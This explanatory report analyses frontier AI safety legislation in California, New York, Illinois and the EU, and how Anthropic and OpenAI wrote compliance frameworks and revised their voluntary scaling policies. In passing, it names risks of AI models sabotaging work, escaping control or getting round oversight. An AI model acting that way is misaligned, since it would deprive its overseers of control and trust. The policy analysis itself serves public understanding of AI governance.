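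The act excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, so a developer doesn't need to plan for a $1 billion drop in a company's stock price.

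The exclusion for public information follows from the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its September analysis that Newsom's experts had recommended this approach. The committee reasoned that a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can put that information together and guide the person through making a pathogen.

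This kind of comparison needs a fixed baseline. If a developer could compare its new model with last year's models, each model might look only slightly more dangerous than the one before, even as the total danger grew. SB 53 avoids this by not counting other foundation models as public sources. OpenAI avoids it by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used online resources from 2023 as its baseline.

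### Where "50 people" and "$1 billion" came from

California's lawmakers adopted the companies' list of dangers but set the scale of harm far lower than the companies had. When Anthropic announced its first RSP, it gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework used figures of the same size for "severe harm".

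The casualty and damage thresholds started with SB 1047, which Fortune (2024) reported concerned harms "such as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million". The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". The July 2025 version of SB 53 replaced that phrase with a threshold of 100 people and raised the damage threshold to $1 billion. New York's legislature had used the same figures a month earlier in the original RAISE Act.

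The death threshold then fell by half, to 50. A later analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection already uses the lower figure, while the bill it describes still sends incident reports to the attorney general. The change therefore came before the September amendments, which sent those reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Most of the later changes narrowed the bill, but this one broadened it. The committee defends the definition's list of dangerous conduct but gives no reason for either number.

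The exact death threshold probably matters less for testing models than for deciding, after something has gone wrong, whether a developer must report an incident. No test of a model's biological knowledge can distinguish between 50 and 100 deaths, and a model that could help start an epidemic would exceed both thresholds.

OpenAI has since adopted the law's figures in its Frontier Governance Framework, which describes systemic risk as including "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage from a single incident. The act also counts serious injuries, which this description omits. OpenAI notes that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

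### One model and three tiers

OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical threats show how a developer applies capability thresholds. For example, someone who has taken an introductory laboratory course might want to use a hypothetical model to make a known biological agent.

At Tier 1, the model has little advantage over a search engine, or gives only minor help to experts. OpenAI's examples of Tier 1 behaviour include finding the relevant scientific literature, troubleshooting common failures and even giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. If the student still can't turn these answers into a working procedure, the model remains at Tier 1.

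The model reaches Tier 2 if it gives the student "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to make the agent. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the student could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Examples at this tier include advice like a specialist's and troubleshooting that works. The tiers therefore differ in whether a person without expertise succeeds because of the model's answers, not in the kind of answer it gives.

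Tier 3 covers two other situations. In one, an expert uses the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In the other, the model is connected to laboratory equipment and completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological agent without human intervention.

Suppose the imaginary model does well on OpenAI's automated tests. These tests are proxies, so a high score shows only that the model may have reached Tier 2. OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. If OpenAI concludes that the model has reached Tier 2, or can't rule that out, it considers whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If they don't, OpenAI holds back the model until it has added enough protection.

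The descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 are almost word for word the "High" and "Critical" biological and chemical thresholds in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with the document that now contains these descriptions, so wording the company wrote for its own use now has legal force in California, though no legislator chose it.

### When a test cannot settle the matter

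The mechanism depends on knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold, which developers have found much harder than they expected. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. They now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high.

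Quick tests are mainly useful for showing that a model lacks a capability. A model that can't answer questions about basic laboratory faults is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult experiment, but even with a model that can answer them, the novice may still fail for lack of manual skill, equipment or patience. OpenAI likewise says that some of its own tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. Such tests therefore became less informative once models started passing them.

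Better evidence takes time to gather. Anthropic supported a large trial in a physical laboratory but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Its definition of the threshold made this problem worse, because an earlier wording of CBRN-3, which METR quotes, described attackers with funding and up to a year to work. By the time a trial under those conditions ended, the company might already have replaced the model being tested.

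When developers are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, they can apply the safeguard anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have done this. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, and says it takes a precautionary approach in ambiguous cases. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Under this approach, a developer has to determine whether it can still show that the model is safe without the extra protection, which doesn't require knowing exactly what the model can do.

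This is a good answer for safeguards that a company can implement alone and at reasonable cost, as Anthropic says it did with ASL-3. It is much less convincing for the higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If a company can't build a safeguard, its only cautious option is to stop, which it will find very hard to justify on the basis of an inconclusive test while its competitors continue.

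Precaution also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would give governments and other companies a reason to act, but the mere fact that a company couldn't rule out a crossing turned out to be a weak argument for rules that bind a whole industry. Anthropic cited this as one reason for restructuring the RSP in 2026.

The EU Code and SB 53 treat uncertainty about a model's capabilities differently. The EU Code requires a safety margin, so a signatory can't simply treat an inconclusive result as reassurance. SB 53 leaves each developer to set out in its framework how it handles uncertainty, so two companies with the same ambiguous results could lawfully make opposite decisions. If a framework promises a safeguard above some threshold, the attorney general may have to show that the model crossed it, which Anthropic could not always establish about its own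 models.

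## The legal duty to write and follow a safety framework

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The law lets each developer choose its own capability thresholds and most of its other safety rules.

### What the framework must cover

The duty applies to developers above the 10^26 threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates. Under the enacted text, which appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

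1. Building national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework.
2. Setting thresholds and using them to assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Applying safeguards based on those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and how well the safeguards work.
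6. Updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how much a developer can change a model before it owes the public a new transparency report.
7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, whether by outsiders or by the developer's own staff.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.
9. Organising the company so that staff carry out these processes.
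10. Managing catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The word "approaches" leaves developers a lot of room. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside testing but doesn't have to commission any. The tenth topic is unusual because it covers models that no customer has used. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, by default every three months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

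The legislature found that such frameworks were already "an industry best practice", and New York's legislators later copied this finding almost word for word. The finding shows that the practice was common among the leading companies, but it includes no evidence that the practice had made any model safer. In the same finding, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The ten topics standardise a framework's headings, but each company still decides what to write under them.

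### Changes, false statements and penalties

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A developer could therefore relax a testing rule, release a model under the relaxed rule the next day and tell the public three weeks later. The act doesn't settle whether the older, published version still applies in the meantime, and the attorney general could argue that it does.

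The act also bans two kinds of false or misleading statements, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. No frontier developer, large or small, may materially mislead people about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This ban also covers statements outside the framework, such as those in blog posts and voluntary policies. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban applies to reasonable statements made in good faith.

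Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur it by failing to publish a compliant document, making a banned statement, failing to report a critical safety incident or breaking its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. The act also doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that skips a promised test on four successive models might have committed one violation or four.

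The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size, at about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million mark. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

As of December 2026, only California's framework duty, which began in January 2026, is in force among the three state duties. New York's starts on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's a year later, so California is the only state that could have brought an enforcement action over a framework so far. Outsiders have little official information on how well developers are complying, because incident reports and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must produce yearly anonymised summaries of these reports.

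### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to write their own "safety and security protocol". But the bill itself set further duties. Besides the shutdown capability and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, it would have required developers to put cybersecurity safeguards in place before training and to assess before release whether the model could cause or enable critical harm.

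SB 1047 would have given outsiders several ways to check on developers. Each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor and, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, send the attorney general a statement of compliance. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The attorney general could have requested unredacted copies of a developer's records. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies for five years but has no clause entitling the attorney general to see them on request.

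The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Inside Global Tech reports that the board would have approved new regulations on compute thresholds and audits, along with guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. People outside the companies would therefore have helped decide what counted as good practice, whereas SB 53 has no such body.

Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30% for a later one. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

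Newsom's veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, supported regulation. "Safety protocols must be adopted", he wrote, and he wanted "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. Apart from his worry about smaller models, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. None of these objections concerned developers writing their own protocols, the part of SB 1047 that survived in SB 53. SB 53 still covers large models regardless of how people use them, but it addresses the complaint about strictness by requiring much less of their developers.

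### What the legislature cut from SB 53

Legislators weakened SB 53 before it passed. The committee lists the changes they made between its July and September hearings to address opponents' concerns. Successive digests of the bill, collected on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site, also show how the wording of the framework duty changed.

| | Earlier versions of SB 53 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
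| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Level of detail | Testing procedures "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to a state agency |
| False statements made reasonably and in good faith | No exception | Exempt |
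| Whistleblower protections | Included contractors | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

The enacted text of SB 53 contains neither the audits nor the $10 million penalty, though some summaries still present both as law. Legislators seem to have removed the audit clause first, in a round of amendments before the main rewrite of 5 September 2025. The clause would have required an independent auditor to report each year on whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and to send the attorney general a summary within 30 days.

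The loss of the words "in specific detail" may matter more than the lower penalty, though the penalty has attracted more attention. Even $10 million would be a minor expense for the largest developers, and if a framework is too vague, no one can tell whether the developer has broken it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York made similar cuts. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers also had to implement appropriate safeguards and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court for an injunction, which might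 have stopped a release.

New York's final text drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending act that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, replaces the earlier article with one based on California's. It also removes the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the clause on injunctions, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState notes that the final act also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The June 2025 version lacks them too, so they were removed before the bill reached Hochul.

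Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This was a fair criticism of the release ban, because a developer would have had to guess which risks a court might later consider unreasonable. But the amendments replaced that legal standard with company documents that can be just as vague.

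Some changes were unfavorable to developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that the first version counted harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities were a "substantial factor" in causing it. The final version drops both conditions. It also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, which is more demanding than California's wording. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, can make rules to implement the act.

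In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement that lists its owners, addresses and contacts. The office can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The final act does not, however, ban releasing a dangerous model.

Illinois used the same ten topics and, like New York, set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has no ban on unsafe releases. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework duty and the yearly independent audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect.

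The EU's Code of Practice controls the content of frameworks more closely, with rules on risk tiers, safety margins and unacceptable risks. The table also includes California for comparison.

| | Who sets the framework's content | Who checks it | Is unsafe release barred? | Are yearly outside audits of compliance required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer, on ten topics | Attorney general | Only if the developer's framework bars it | No |
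| New York, final RAISE Act | The developer, "in detail" on the same topics; a state office can add rules | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Only if the developer's framework bars it | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, on the same topics | Independent auditor and attorney general | Only if the developer's framework bars it | Yes, from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, within requirements set by the Code | European Commission | Yes, but the developer judges which risks are acceptable | No |

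### The advantage of a vague framework

All three state laws penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose two developers each have one outside team test a new model for three weeks. The first had promised in its framework that two outside teams would test every model for four weeks, so it has broken its framework and could face a penalty. The second probably hasn't broken its framework, because it had promised only to "seek external input where appropriate".

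The danger of breaking a promise grows with the number of precise promises a developer makes. If a developer makes 20 promises that an outsider could check, and has an independent 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, the chance that it breaks at least one is 1 - 0.95^20, or about 64%. With four such promises, the chance is about 19%. These figures are invented, but a company's lawyers would reason in much the same way and advise it to delete promises it doesn't have to make.

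Companies could once win trust with precise promises without taking on legal risk. These laws add that risk, so the duty could make frameworks less informative than the voluntary ones that legislators admired. A company can also keep its more ambitious goals in a voluntary policy and use more legally cautious wording in a separate compliance document. California's ban on misleading statements limits this only slightly, because it bars a company from claiming to run tests that it doesn't run, but missing a sincerely set goal does not by itself violate it.

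The small penalty weakens the argument somewhat. A company worth billions of dollars is unlikely to rewrite its safety policy just to avoid a $1 million fine, and it may value a reputation for being specific. But a vague framework also avoids the bad publicity of a state lawsuit, so companies still have an incentive to be vague, though its strength is uncertain.

### Minimum content

A developer can't escape its duties by writing a minimal framework. Under SB 53, publishing a framework that leaves out any of the ten topics would itself be a violation. One that only repeated the statute's headings might also fail to comply, since it wouldn't describe any approach. The act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help an attorney general who argued for a demanding reading.

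This sets a minimum for which subjects a framework must cover, but it is much less certain how precisely the framework must cover them. A company that writes "We do not currently use outside evaluators" has clearly described its approach and probably satisfies the fifth topic. The vaguer statement "We seek external input where appropriate" might also satisfy it.

Legislators had considered a better solution. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, required a protocol detailed enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The promise of two teams for four weeks meets this standard, unlike a promise qualified by "where appropriate". SB 1047 had a similar rule. ASIS International reports that a protocol had to state its requirements "objectively and with detail". Neither rule became law, and the New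 York legislature had already dropped its clause when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025.

A law that required developers to specify their tests for dangerous capabilities would add little burden, because developers can change their frameworks whenever they like, provided that they publish the change and a reason within 30 days. A reasonable argument against such a requirement is that it could hold developers to outdated tests. Tests do go out of date quickly, as Anthropic found when its models began to pass most of its quick biology tests, but developers could replace them by amending their frameworks.

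### Public comparison

Publishing the frameworks might discourage vagueness even without action by the courts. Journalists, researchers and customers can compare two frameworks and ask why one company promises less than another. The legislature expected something like this, and listed competition among the benefits of transparency in its findings. METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies shows that outsiders can make such comparisons.

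Comparing frameworks has limits, however. The Assembly committee observed that companies' model cards vary widely in detail, which can give the false impression that some models are safer than others. Frameworks could mislead in the same way, because a company that describes its difficulties frankly may look worse than one that barely mentions them. Developers can also redact a framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, but the most specific passages are often the easiest to justify removing.

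Public pressure also works only if someone can act on it. A government department that buys a model can demand better promises from the developer, but most people can't. Comparing companies' promises is probably most useful for keeping one company from falling far behind its rivals. It helps much less if all of them become vaguer together.

### Independent audits

Illinois has tried to make its auditors independent and competent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety, and must see unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

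The auditor mainly determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework section, including the duty to follow its own framework. The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework would keep people safe. If a developer promises four weeks of testing, the auditor can check that against contracts and test records. If it promises to seek input "where appropriate", the auditor can check little more than whether somebody at the company considered the question.

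On their own, audits could even give companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague. Suppose the attorney general would discover one in ten broken promises without an audit and eight in ten with one. Audits would then raise the expected penalty eightfold for a developer with a precise framework, while a developer with a vague one would still expect a penalty close to zero because there would be few clear breaches to find. Audits are still very useful where a framework contains definite promises.

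Two parts of the Illinois report reduce this problem. The auditor must describe the audit's methods and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. A good auditor could use these parts to show that a framework contained little to test. The developer would then have to publish that criticism, subject to redactions.

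Employees can also reveal breaches that outsiders would miss. California protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations of the act to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But whistleblowers, like auditors, can only report a breach of the framework if it states clearly what the developer must do.

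### Guidance from regulators

Regulators could specify how precise a framework has to be. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. Ziosi and the other contributors expect these early choices to shape for years how the state manages AI risk. In their account, the act relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify what the companies claim.

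This arrangement relies much more on trusting developers than on checking them. Under SB 53, the state can learn from incident reports, confidential summaries and whistleblowers, and it can sue, but the law doesn't require audits or expressly give the state a right to inspect a developer. The Carnegie contributors themselves write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

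It is also unclear who in California could decide how detailed frameworks should be. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier model", and the Office of Emergency Services can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. The act does not expressly authorize either of them to set standards for frameworks. The attorney general could publish an opinion on what makes a framework compliant, or sue over a very vague one and let a court decide. A ruling would carry more weight than an opinion, but it would take longer and the state might lose.

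New York is better placed to require specific commitments, because its act already requires frameworks to go into detail and the new office can make rules to implement that requirement. The office could, for instance, require a developer to state who will run each test, when, and what result would delay a release. Developers might challenge such a rule as going beyond the act, but the act's phrase "in detail" gives the office a firmer basis than anything in California's text. A developer that used the same framework in both states would then be making those commitments in California too, where the attorney general could enforce them.

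## What happened when companies revised their frameworks

SB 53's framework requirement took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document to comply and kept their older safety policies as voluntary ones. Within two months, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and removed its best-known promise.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It describes how the company assesses and limits the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said that much of the framework had evolved from its practices under the RSP. It also said that the RSP would remain a voluntary statement of best practice, even where it "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law requires.

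In the same announcement, Anthropic said that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition grew. In context, Anthropic meant transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and issuing system cards, though out of context the statement sounds like a guarantee for everything in the RSP. Readers could easily have expected the law to preserve the RSP's promises too, because Anthropic had said when it endorsed the bill that SB 53 would formalize existing practices, and had named the RSP as an example.

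### What RSP version 3 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. It dropped earlier versions' description of the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time.

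The old promise was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up recklessly. The second version, in October 2024, extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

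Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It turned its commitment to protect model weights from state-level attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with references to cyber operations.

Anthropic's removal of one threshold looks awkwardly timed. The lower of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research concerned a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. In the meantime, it had published a report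 on the model's sabotage risks, which served a similar purpose, so the removal mattered less in practice than its timing suggests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do. It also keeps the officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

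The main additions were the nonbinding Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report must estimate the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify that danger. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models pose the risk anyway.

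The new version still requires delay in two situations. In one, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it is safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

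### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it could not meet the highest safeguard levels alone. It had considered defining those levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided this would go against the policy's purpose.

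A further reason, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

These arguments explain well why a company would drop safeguards that would make it lose its place in the market, but they don't explain every deletion. Writing an affirmative case, for example, takes staff time but wouldn't have let a rival overtake Anthropic. Williams and Freund similarly think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, without giving up much.

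### GovAI's criticism and partial defence

Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A pause would have been a costly, public signal that might have pushed governments to act. A report that admits to high risk while defending the release won't get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. Finally, they argued that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for regulation.

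They came to a more positive view after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but it would have been tempted to argue that each model added little risk. They thought the most honest course was to drop the promise and explain why. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

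Their defence relies heavily on the Risk Reports, and they conceded that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself. In November 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its reviewers had seen extensive private data. The public saw less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The new system therefore produced a real disagreement, but readers can't judge who was right.

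The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) remained critical, urging Anthropic to reverse part of the revision and saying that companies' frameworks in general have "weak teeth".

### Later versions, and a pause without a promise

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, does not bring back the implied promise, but it says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. It also lets the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report. It requires less internal openness than version 3.0, which promised fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Now those reports have to go to at least 200 employees.

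The threshold for automated AI research changed most. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, which could mean either doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic settled on doubling progress. If a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Version 3.4 adds that the threshold isn't met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Under that version, a model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

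On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible, but they show how much the result depends on whether a company assesses one model or its whole research programme.

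On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had deleted the language implying that it would do so. The pause suggests that Anthropic could stop without that promise, but a company that pauses voluntarily can generally resume whenever it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed putting some restraint into law, with outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. His proposal partly answers the complaint that the company wasn't pushing for regulation.

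### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet what it calls the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document for regulators and another for its own purposes, and each company's two documents differ in what they cover.

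| | Voluntary policy | Compliance document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: severity of harm | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Statutory definitions, such as SB 53's |
| Anthropic: risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation |
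| OpenAI: severity of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (2025 version) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| OpenAI: models | No dependence on legal compute thresholds | Models covered by SB 53 or by the EU's rules on systemic risk |

OpenAI's compliance document and its voluntary Preparedness Framework each cover cases that the other does not, so the compliance document is not a minimum that the framework builds on. A dangerous model trained with little computation could fall under the Preparedness Framework alone. An incident that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under the compliance document, but would be well below the scale of harm the Preparedness Framework describes.

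### Which document the law binds

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own "frontier AI framework". OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is that document, and Anthropic uses its compliance framework for the same purpose. If either company breaks a rule that appears only in its voluntary policy, California can't penalise it under this requirement. The ban on misleading statements still applies to both the frameworks and the voluntary policies.

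The boundary is slightly unclear at OpenAI because its compliance document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs releases. The attorney general could argue that this makes the appendix part of the legal framework, and OpenAI could reply that referring readers to the appendix doesn't commit the company to following it.

For the same reason, SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes did not apply to RSP version 3. The duty was already in force in February 2026, but it covered Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic still published a long justification for the revision on the day it took effect. The RSP has a stricter deadline than SB 53, because it requires Anthropic to publish a new version by its effective date, while SB 53 allows 30 days afterwards.

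If Anthropic had used the RSP as its legal framework, the state could have enforced the old promises until 24 February. Anthropic could still have dropped them that day, because SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks but doesn't require the justification to be good. Keeping the two documents separate spared Anthropic some legal risk but probably didn't affect whether the promises survived.

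The split may matter more for how companies word their promises. In its compliance document, OpenAI says it "may solicit" input from outside experts. Anthropic's voluntary policy is far more exact about external reviews. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, it receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days. This fits the prediction that lawyers will keep precise promises out of enforceable documents, although a comparison between two companies can't prove it. The Future of Life Institute also found evidence against the prediction, as five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached.

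### Harmful manipulation

In one case, the law restored a subject that a company had dropped from its framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks when it revised the Preparedness Framework in 2025. A few months later, the EU's Code of Practice included harmful manipulation among its four named risks. OpenAI's compliance document therefore covers harmful manipulation, which it defines to include influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

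OpenAI says that it is "still in the early stages" of an approach to manipulation, but that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks. It gives manipulation a single paragraph instead of tiers, and warns there that "this risk tier" may change substantially, without ever describing one.

OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand, and it also argues that manipulation is a new area of systemic risk. Monitoring has some merit, because a persuasive paragraph is harmless by itself. An influence operation also needs accounts, an audience and coordination, which a company can look for in how people use its product. But monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has started, and can't detect one at all if someone runs a stolen copy of the model elsewhere.

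The claim of novelty is less convincing, since OpenAI had defined four risk levels for persuasion in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's framework also introduced an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

Anthropic made a similar change. Its December 2025 announcement did not list manipulation among the risks in its compliance framework, but by July 2026 Anthropic did list it. The RSP's thresholds still do not include it. SB 53 has no manipulation category, so the EU code is the most likely cause.

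### Where the law held and where it gave way

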